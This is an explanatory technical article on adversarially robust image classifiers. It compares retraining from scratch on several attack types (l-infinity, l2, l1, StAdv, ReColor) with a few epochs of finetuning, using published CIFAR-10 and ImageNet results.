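# Finetuning or retraining an adversarially robust classifier for a new threat model

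## Threat models, adversarial training and the defender's choice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an image classifier may label a photo of a cat as a truck after someone adds a faint pattern to its pixels, even though a person still sees a cat. An adversarially robust classifier is one trained to withstand such alterations, but its robustness extends little beyond the kinds used in training. Researchers and attackers keep finding new kinds, so the owner of a robust classifier will probably encounter one that the training left out. The owner can then train the existing model for a short while longer (finetuning) or train a new model from random weights against every attack known by then (retraining from scratch). The two options differ in training time, robustness to old and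 new attacks, and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Threat models

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that assigns to each input x a set T(x) of altered inputs, defined by a type of change and a strength. It distinguishes this set from the attack procedure, the algorithm that searches the set for an input the model gets wrong. A better algorithm searching the same set is a stricter test of robustness the model should already have, but a new set requires robustness the model may never have learned.

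Most of the research defines the set by a distance. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels) on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses three distances with their usual limits. Under l-infinity, all the numbers may change at once, but each by at most 8/255, about 3% of the scale. Under l2, the square root of the summed squared changes can be at most 0.5. Under l1, the summed absolute changes can be at most 12. The inputs within a limit form a "ball" around the original image, with the limit as its radius.

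None of these balls contains another. An attacker bound by l1 can make a few large changes, such as raising twelve of the image's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is more than thirty times the l-infinity limit. An attacker bound by l-infinity can change every number slightly, by 8/255, which adds up to an l1 distance of about 96, eight times the l1 limit.

Many attacks fall outside this family. StAdv moves pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts the colours of an image. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses both at the strengths set in the papers that introduced them, 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColor. Other attacks use JPEG compression, simulated weather, or patches that allow any change inside a small region.

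### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a loss L small on average, where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is for an input x with correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

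S is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's task of finding weights that keep the loss low even so. Nobody can solve either exactly for a neural network, so the trainer alternates between approximations. For the inner task the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an l-infinity ball repeats the update

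$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where α is the size of a step and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the ball if it has left.

In each training step, the program takes a batch of images (128 in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 runs) and moves each to a random starting point inside its ball. It then takes ten attack steps with the weights fixed. At each step, it computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value, shifts every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After the tenth, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and updates the weights once. It then discards the altered images, because the weights will have changed by the next epoch (one full pass through the training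 data) and the attack must be run again. Ten attack steps and one weight update require roughly eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. These passes account for most of the computation in building a robust model, which is why owners would like to avoid doing it twice.

The worst change to an image depends on the weights, so updating the weights at the altered images might not lower the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst point gives a direction of descent for the whole problem. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate worst point, so the justification is partly empirical. The training loss on attacked images fell steadily in their runs, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around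 a single image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. When they trained against an attack with one large step instead, the networks overfitted to that attack at large radii and showed no robustness to PGD.

The threat model determines the perturbation set S and the direction of each attack step. If S is an l2 ball instead of an l-infinity ball and each step follows the normalised gradient, the same loop trains the model for l2 robustness. The objective does not reward robustness to changes outside S. A trainer who knows of several attacks can run them all on each input and train on the one with the highest loss (MAX) or on their average loss (AVG), which takes correspondingly more computation.

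### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. When a model is tested against several attacks, average accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies, and union accuracy is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every attack.

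Suppose a model is tested on ten images. It classifies images 1 to 5 correctly under attack A and images 3 to 7 correctly under attack B, so its robust accuracy is 50% against each attack and 50% on average. It classifies only images 3, 4 and 5 correctly under both attacks, so its union accuracy is 30%. With the same two robust accuracies, union accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if the two sets of images did not overlap, to 50%, if they were identical. Union accuracy therefore has to be computed from per-image results.

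Union accuracy is the better guide for security, because an attacker who has found a weakness will keep using it. Dai and colleagues make this point in their 2024 paper. They also add a harsher measure in which the attacker applies several kinds of change to one image in sequence, which union accuracy does not cover.

All of these figures depend on the strength of the attacks used to measure them. An attack that fails to find a misclassified input inside the ball does not prove that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks scored 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The gap can be larger when a different research group does the evaluation. Croce and Hein ran stronger attacks on a published model whose developers had reported 47.0% union accuracy over the three balls, and measured 41.4%. A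 difference that large can reverse the ranking of two training methods.

The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that need no tuning, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's outputs. Using varied attacks helps because some classifiers resist one kind of attack almost completely but remain vulnerable to another. Attacks with similar overall success also often succeed on different images, so taking the worst result for each image lowers the measured accuracy further. A good AutoAttack result still does not guarantee robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard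 of more than 120 defences, lists the best known accuracy of each beside its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

Robustness is tested less thoroughly outside the l-p family. In the main comparisons of their 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues ran the full AutoAttack for l2 and l-infinity but a single 20-step optimisation for StAdv and ReColor, so the accuracies they report under StAdv and ReColor deserve somewhat less confidence.

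### How far robustness carries over

Croce and Hein trained a small network, a ResNet-18, from random weights against each of the three balls separately and tested every model against all three. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over three runs.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
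| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The l-infinity model classifies 48.1% of images correctly under the attack it trained on, but only 6.3% under l1. Its union accuracy is also 6.3%, so l1 alone accounts for the model's weakness, and practically every image that survived the l1 attack survived the others too. The model trained against l1 is weaker under l-infinity than under l1, but the gap is narrower. Croce and Hein find this reasonable because the two limits permit very different changes to an image. Robustness transfers much better to l2, and the l-infinity model is even more accurate under l2 than under its own attack. For these networks, an l2 radius of 0.5 is a milder threat than an l-infinity radius of 8/255, so percentages in different columns do not measure the same difficulty. It is fairer to compare models within a column. Under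 l2, the l-infinity model reaches 59.7%, compared with 68.7% for the model trained on l2.

Robustness can fail almost completely against attacks of other types. Dai and colleagues trained a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, against l2 attacks and measured accuracies of 69.7% under l2, 44.94% under ReColor, 28.41% under l-infinity and 2.08% under StAdv. Its union accuracy is 1.24%, although its average accuracy over the four attacks, 36.28%, suggests middling robustness.

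### The defender's problem

Researchers have mostly treated robustness as a single round in which the defender trains a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error exceeds some threshold. Dai and colleagues (2024) object that this gives no guidance to someone who has already deployed a model when a new attack appears. They propose a setting called continual adaptive robustness, which Dai and colleagues (2025) restate in simpler form.

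Each attack P has a time T(P) at which the defender learns of it. The knowledge set K(t) holds every attack known by time t, and it only grows. The defender's loss at time t is the union loss over that set:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{P \in K(t)} \ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\,y\big)\right]$$

where h is the model in use and P(x, y, h) is the input as altered by attack P. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is simply 100% minus union accuracy. The definition then fixes a grace period Δt and two tolerances, δ_known and the larger δ_unknown. While any attack in the set is newer than Δt, the loss may rise as high as δ_unknown. At all other times it must stay at or below δ_known.

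Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ_known is 60%, δ_unknown is 90% and the grace period is three days. Union accuracy must then be at least 10% during the three days after a new attack is discovered and at least 40% at all other times. By the end of the grace period, the defender needs a model that is back at 40% with the new attack included. The l2 model above has 2.08% accuracy under StAdv, so its union accuracy would fall below the 10% minimum on the day StAdv became known. To meet the definition, a model must therefore already have some robustness to attacks that were absent from its training.

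The 2025 version omits two parts of the 2024 paper. The first is a separate tolerance for errors on clean inputs, which applies at all times and stops a defender from achieving robustness with a model that is useless on ordinary data. The second is the attacker's own knowledge. A research group may publish a new attack, so that both sides learn of it together, or the company's security team may find it first. But an adversary may also find an attack and keep it secret, in which case K(t) does not change while the model fails in use.

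Both versions also assume that the defender learns how the attack works and can therefore generate altered copies of labelled training images. This is reasonable for an attack published with its code. It is less reasonable when the defender has only a few suspicious inputs from the live system, without correct labels or the unaltered originals. An attacker may also have planted those inputs to corrupt the update. Dai and colleagues treat this situation as a separate and harder problem, which they call adversarial resilience.

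When K(t) grows, the defender has three options, and each makes a different part of the definition harder to meet. Leaving the model alone takes no time or compute, but the defender then relies entirely on the model's robustness to attacks it never trained on. On a broad benchmark that the 2024 paper cites, the best available method kept 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, so this option works only for a defender with a very high δ_known. Retraining from scratch on everything in K(t) makes it harder to finish within the grace period. Existing methods for training on several attacks at once need the full list in advance, and Dai and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the defender has to start over each time a new attack is discovered.

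Finetuning makes the update much shorter. In the 2025 experiments, initial training lasts 100 epochs and each round of finetuning lasts 10. Croce and Hein finetune on CIFAR-10 for 3 epochs, while their full training of the ResNet-18 takes 80. But finetuning can make δ_known harder to meet, because a model that adapts to a new attack can lose robustness to earlier ones (forgetting), and those losses count in full in the union. Dai and colleagues, who advocate finetuning, say it remains unclear, in theory and in experiment, whether finetuning or training from scratch is better.

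## Retraining from scratch on all known attacks

A defender who retrains has to fit several attacks into one training loop. If the known attacks permit the sets of changes S₁ to Sₙ, the natural objective is the single-attack objective with S replaced by the union of those sets. This objective targets union accuracy directly, but its inner maximum is harder to approximate, because a search confined to one set cannot reach a worst point outside it. The methods below approximate this maximum in different ways and require different amounts of compute.

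### Four ways to combine attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed MAX and AVG, which train on the worst attack for each image or on all of them together:

$$L_{\mathrm{MAX}} = \max_{k} L(\theta, A_k(x), y) \qquad L_{\mathrm{AVG}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_k(x), y)$$

where A_k(x) is the copy of x that attack k produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has a loss of 2.0 under l-infinity, 1.1 under l2 and 1.7 under l1. MAX trains on the l-infinity copy and discards the other two. AVG trains on all three, with a loss of 1.6. With three attacks of ten steps each, either method takes thirty attack steps per weight update instead of ten, so training costs nearly three times as much as it does against one attack. The cost keeps growing in proportion to the number of attacks.

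Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that each of these attacks searches only its own ball and makes no use of the extra room in the others. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), merges the attacks into one. It starts from δ = 0 and repeats two operations:

$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_p}\left(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\right) \;\text{ for each norm } p, \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L(\theta, x+\delta_p^{t+1}, y)$$

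Here v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in norm p. For l-infinity and l2, it is the PGD step described earlier. For l1, the steepest step would change only the pixel value with the largest gradient, which is very slow, so in practice the step changes many values with large gradients at once. MSD tries one candidate step per norm, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there, so an attack can begin with an l-infinity step and continue with an l1 step. The candidates share one gradient, so each step needs one backward pass and three forward passes. According to Croce and Hein, training with MSD takes roughly twice as much computation as training against one attack. MSD only works with attacks that add a change to the pixel values and follow a gradient, so it can't include an attack that tries out small rotations of the image.

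Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, introduced the cheapest method, stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which samples attacks at random. For each batch the program draws one attack, each with probability 1/n, and runs only that one:

$$k \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\{1,\dots,n\}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{SAT}} = L(\theta, A_k(x), y)$$

A step takes about as much compute as it does with a single attack, no matter how many attacks are on the list. Averaged over the draws, the SAT loss equals the AVG loss, and *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) accordingly treats the two as algorithms for the same objective. However, the updates are noisier, and each attack appears in only one batch out of n. Madaan and colleagues conjecture that this is enough as long as training covers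 all the attacks over time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28-10 from random weights with each method, using the usual radii for the three balls. They included their own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which trains only on l1 and l-infinity attacks, one per batch, and relies on robustness to those two carrying over to l2. The figures are percentages of test images, averaged over repeated runs.

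| Network | Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MAX | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-18 | MSD | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AT | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-18 | SAT | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-18 | AVG | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MAX | 48.4 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 54.6 | 47.4 |
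| WideResNet-28-10 | MSD | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | E-AT | 46.6 | 66.2 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | SAT | 45.9 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 45.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | AVG | 45.4 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 45.1 |

In every row, union accuracy is within two points of accuracy under l-infinity. Nearly every image classified correctly under the l-infinity attack is also classified correctly under the other two, so a method raises union accuracy mainly by raising l-infinity robustness. MAX does this without being set to favour l-infinity. When Croce and Hein recorded which attack produced the highest loss during MAX training of the ResNet-18, it was usually the l-infinity attack. The l1 attack did so three to four times less often, and the l2 attack almost never did.

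AVG gives the three attacks equal weight throughout. On the ResNet-18, MAX is 4.9 points more accurate than AVG under l-infinity, but 3.5 points less accurate under l1 and 2.4 points less accurate under l2. Union accuracy rises with l-infinity accuracy, while average accuracy over the three attacks falls slightly. MAX also has lower clean accuracy than AVG on both networks.

Some of the differences are too small to matter. On the ResNet-18, MAX and MSD are 0.1 points apart, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 or 0.8 points. The 3.9-point difference between MAX and AVG is well above that variation. On the larger network, all five methods are within 2.3 points of each other.

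E-AT takes the same compute per step as SAT and reaches a higher union accuracy on both networks, probably partly because SAT uses a third of its batches for l2, the attack that MAX almost never selects. But dropping l2 does not explain the whole difference. Croce and Hein ran a version of E-AT that draws its two attacks with equal probability, instead of favouring the one with the higher current error. It matched full E-AT on the ResNet-18, at 42.4%, but reached only 45.1% on the WideResNet, slightly below SAT.

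The rows differ in their training attacks as well as their objectives. For SAT and E-AT, Croce and Hein generated the training attacks with APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD used in AutoAttack. For MAX, AVG and MSD, they used plain PGD and an l1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh. They tested every model with APGD, so MAX might have done better still if it had been trained with APGD. The two networks also differ in training as well as size. The ResNet-18 had 80 epochs of standard adversarial training, while the WideResNet had 30 epochs with a different loss function.

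Retraining on several attacks also gives some protection against unknown attacks, which matters for a defender who must maintain a minimum level of robustness when a new one appears. Croce and Hein tested their WideResNets on eight attacks not used to train any of them, including patches, altered borders, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression. The union accuracy over the eight was 15.9% for E-AT, 15.3% for MAX, 10.9% for AVG, and 8.6% for the best model trained on a single norm. These accuracies are all low, but the ranking suggests that the choice of objective also affects robustness to attacks not used in training.

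Combining known attacks can also lower a retrained model's accuracy further. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model with MAX on l-infinity changes and on small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change per image and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each. For l-infinity and l1 changes, combining them lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

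### Why robustness to different attacks can conflict

None of the five ResNet-18 models matches the specialists trained on a single norm. The l-infinity specialist scores 48.1% under l-infinity attacks, and the l2 and l1 specialists score higher under their own attacks. A network that matched all three specialists, with failures that overlapped as much as possible, would have a union accuracy of 48.1%, while the best measured union accuracy is 44.0%.

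Tramèr and Boneh made this calculation for their own CIFAR-10 models, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 and an l1 limit of about 7.8. Their specialists reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so a network with no trade-off could have had a union accuracy of 66.2%. MAX reached 61.1% and AVG 59.4%.

They also prove that such a shortfall can be unavoidable, using an artificial classification task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

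$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,d$$

with η = α/√d for some positive constant α. The feature x₀ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the others is a very weak clue, a normally distributed number whose mean leans slightly towards the label, but together they are informative.

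With d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03. If p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time, while one that adds up the weak features is right about 99.9% of the time, because their sum averages 300 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100.

Suppose an l-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. The attacker can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which moves the average sum from 300 to −300, but a change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of x₀. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. The classifier that uses x₀ therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and falls to 5% under l1. The classifier that adds up the weak features keeps about 99.9% under l1 and falls to about 0.1% under l-infinity.

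A more elaborate classifier cannot escape the problem. When the l-infinity attacker alters an input with label +1, the result has an x₀ typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. When the l1 attacker flips x₀ in an input with label −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. The correct answers differ, and nothing in the input shows which attack took place. Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse combination. Its accuracies are then

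$$\text{under l-infinity: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b) \qquad \text{under l1: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + b - a)$$

The two always add up to 1, so the average accuracy over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. Union accuracy cannot exceed this average.

The bound holds for every classifier, regardless of its training data or compute, but it depends on assumptions about the attacks and the data. The limits must be large enough for each attacker to imitate the other class perfectly in one group of features. The features must also be independent given the label, since otherwise a mismatch between the altered and unaltered groups might reveal the attack. Tramèr and Boneh show that, with other settings of the same task, a non-linear classifier can resist both attacks. They also prove a slightly weaker conflict between robustness to l-infinity changes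 and robustness to small rotations or shifts.

Photographs do not obviously meet these assumptions. At the usual limits, a person can generally still recognise a cat after either attack, so the altered cats and trucks remain distinguishable. Tramèr and Boneh claim only that networks may rely on superficial image statistics that share some properties with the artificial features. Consistent with this, their MAX and AVG models reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and fell short only on test images. They suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to learn features that withstand both attacks.

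### Losses caused by the training procedure

A conflict in the data would limit every training method equally, so if two groups use the same objective and architecture and one gets a much better model, the difference must come from the training. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with MAX and reported a union accuracy of 34.9%, using an l-infinity limit of 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255. Croce and Hein's MAX model reached 44.0%. The difference is similar for SAT on the WideResNet-28-10, where Madaan and colleagues measured 35.0% and Croce and Hein measured 45.7% with a larger l1 ball.

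Madaan and colleagues' additions to SAT may have compensated mainly for a weakness in its first implementation. They added a penalty for inconsistent outputs and a learned noise generator, which raised their union accuracy from 35.0% to 41.4%. But when Croce and Hein trained the full method with the original code and an l1 limit of 12, it reached 43.3%, less than their own SAT without the additions.

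MAX and AVG were also hard to tune in Maini and colleagues' experiments. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, only 10% of the MAX configurations they tried had a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD configurations had one above 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the difficulty on MNIST to gradient masking, in which a network becomes hard to attack by gradient without becoming robust. Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white, and networks trained against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3 learn filters that ignore any change below about that size. An l1 or l2 attacker can exceed this threshold at a few pixels, but below it the gradient doesn't help the attacker choose which ones. Their l-infinity model kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 14.0% under an l2 attack that does not use gradients. When training uses l2 examples generated with PGD, masking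 lowers the training loss while real robustness stays low. Both the MAX and AVG models learned to mask gradients in this way, and the MAX model's union accuracy was 52.4%.

Weak evaluation can hide such losses. Maini and colleagues' MSD model for CIFAR-10 is the published model mentioned earlier, whose union accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4% under Croce and Hein's attacks. Its l2 accuracy hardly changed, but its l1 accuracy fell from 53.0% to 46.5% and its l-infinity accuracy from 48.0% to 43.1%. Croce and Hein's slightly larger l-infinity limit may explain a little of the l-infinity drop, but the l1 limit was 12 in both tests.

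Croce and Hein's MSD implementation reached 43.9%, so the method can do better than the original model. Maini and colleagues reported that MSD led MAX by 12.1 points and AVG by 6.4, but in Croce and Hein's comparison it is level with MAX and leads AVG by 3.8. When Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on Maini and colleagues' MNIST models, union accuracy fell from 58.4% to 48.7% for MSD and from 42.1% to 20.3% for MAX.

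### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still build on these objectives or use them as baselines. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) samples one norm per batch, as SAT does, and studies the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses bandit methods, which repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards.

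Some of the new results are hard to compare with older ones because they were measured differently. *Generalist++* (2025) trains AVG, MSD and E-AT from scratch as baselines, but its "union" figure is only the mean of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method and claims the best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It uses two sets of perturbation limits, one with a much smaller l-infinity ball than usual (2/255) and the other with a much larger l2 ball (1.5).

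*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) changes the architecture as well as the training, using several expert networks and a router that determines how to combine them for each input. Union accuracy over all three norms rises from 15.21% with MSD to 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, and from 35.84% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100, which has larger images.

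## How a few epochs of finetuning transfer robustness

Finetuning starts from a model that already resists one attack and continues its adversarial training on other attacks for a small fraction of the original schedule. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier work that had used finetuning to transfer robustness from one l-p norm to another, or to several at once. Most later papers on the subject use their 2022 method as a baseline.

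### The procedure

On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein finetune for three epochs, using the same training loop and batch size of 128 as in full adversarial training. The main difference is the learning rate. In full training of the ResNet-18, it stays at 0.05 for 70 epochs and falls to 0.005 for the last ten. In finetuning, it starts at 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better for the network, and they divide it by ten at the start of each later epoch. A run that starts at 0.05 therefore ends at 0.0005, and the weights change most early in the run.

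CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so three epochs take about 1,170 weight updates, compared with about 31,000 for full training. Some starting models were also trained on extra images. When these models are finetuned, half of each batch comes from a pool of 500,000 additional images, which doubles the number of updates per epoch.

ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, and the images are larger than CIFAR-10's. Finetuning on ImageNet lasts one epoch, with the learning rate divided by ten after each third. With a batch size of 256, that epoch has about 5,000 updates, over four times as many as the three epochs on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limits are 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. The l1 attack takes 15 steps and the l-infinity attack takes 5, because the worst l1 perturbation is harder to find.

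Except where another method is named, the finetuning runs below use E-AT, which never trains on l2 attacks.

### Transfer to all three norms

Croce and Hein took most of their starting models from public collections. The table gives robust accuracy in percent before and after finetuning. An asterisk marks models trained with extra images.

| Starting model | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
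| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, l-infinity | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16*, l-infinity | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16*, l2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, l1 | 22.0 → 40.3 | 64.8 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 55.7 | 22.0 → 40.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l-infinity | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
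| ImageNet, XCiT-S, l-infinity | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l2 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

The WideResNet-70-16 trained for l-infinity gains 43.1 points of union accuracy to reach 51.2%, the best result reported for the three balls at the time. Its l2 accuracy rises to 78.2%, close to the 81.7% of the same architecture trained for l2, even though finetuning uses no l2 attacks. XCiT-S, a vision transformer, goes from 2.7% to 26.7%, so the method also works outside the convolutional networks that most of this research uses. Nobody had previously reported robustness to several norms on ImageNet.

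The gain comes with a loss of robustness in the original norm. The WideResNet-70-16 loses 11.3 points under l-infinity, while the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 loses only 4.9. Across the five l-infinity models that Croce and Hein finetuned on CIFAR-10, those that started out more robust tended to lose more robustness. The l2 model on ImageNet is an exception and improves under all three attacks. Its original training used an l2 radius of 3, while the test uses 2, so it had some surplus robustness.

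The CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is negligible compared with a gain of 40 points, but it matters when two finetuned models are only a point or two apart.

The direct comparison between finetuning and training from scratch uses a ResNet-18, because nobody trained the largest networks from random weights on all three norms. Averaged over five runs, three epochs of E-AT finetuning bring an l-infinity model to 42.2% union accuracy, compared with 42.4% for E-AT from scratch. Croce and Hein also finetuned with the other four methods. SAT and AVG reach 41.0% and 40.6%, slightly above their results from scratch. MAX and MSD reach 42.2% and 42.6%, 1.8 and 1.3 points below their results from scratch. Quick transfer therefore works without E-AT, but three epochs do not recover the full advantage that MAX and MSD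 have when trained from scratch.

### Transfer to a single new norm

Croce and Hein also finetuned models on one new norm alone. The table shows robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, again after three epochs.

| Starting model | Finetuned on | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16*, l-infinity | – | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| | l2 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| | l1 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
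| WideResNet-70-16*, l2 | – | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | l-infinity | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | l1 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18, l1 | – | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| | l-infinity | 44.2 | 66.6 | 25.4 |
| | l2 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 39.7 |

Finetuning the l-infinity WideResNet on l2 brings it to 80.0% under l2, within two points of the l2 specialist. The ResNet-18 that started from l1 reaches 69.8% under l2, about a point more than one trained for l2 from random weights. Finetuning for l-infinity leaves larger gaps. The l2 WideResNet reaches 58.5%, seven points below the l-infinity specialist, and the ResNet-18 reaches 44.2%, about four points below the ResNet-18 specialist.

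The 70.2% under l1 is 9.9 points above the previous record, but that record came from the ResNet-18 in the table, a much smaller network trained without extra images. The experiments do not include a WideResNet-70-16 trained from scratch for l1, so they do not show whether finetuning does better or worse than full training under l1.

On ImageNet, one epoch of finetuning on l1 raises XCiT-S's accuracy under l1 attack from 2.7% to 33.9%, 5.5 points higher than E-AT achieves. The weakness in transfer to l-infinity does not reappear on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained for l2 and finetuned on l-infinity reaches 31.5% accuracy under l-infinity attack, compared with 29.8% for the same group's ResNet-50 trained for l-infinity.

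A defender who must also resist the old attack can't use most of these models. Finetuning the l-infinity WideResNet on l1 alone lowers its accuracy under l-infinity attacks by 31.7 points, almost three times the drop with E-AT, and leaves its union accuracy at 33.9% at most.

### What the starting model contributes

To test whether starting from a robust model matters, Croce and Hein finetuned two ResNet-18s with E-AT for different numbers of epochs. One had only ordinary training and no measurable robustness to any of the three attacks, and the other was the l-infinity model. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from single runs.

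| Epochs of finetuning | Ordinary start | l-infinity start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 33.4 | 43.1 | 9.7 |
| 7 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 3.2 |

Starting from the robust model gives an 11.4-point advantage after three epochs, and the advantage shrinks steadily as finetuning continues. The l-infinity model has almost finished adapting after five epochs, and its later changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.8 points at three epochs). The ordinary model is still improving at fifteen epochs, and its accuracy on unaltered images remains well below the l-infinity model's.

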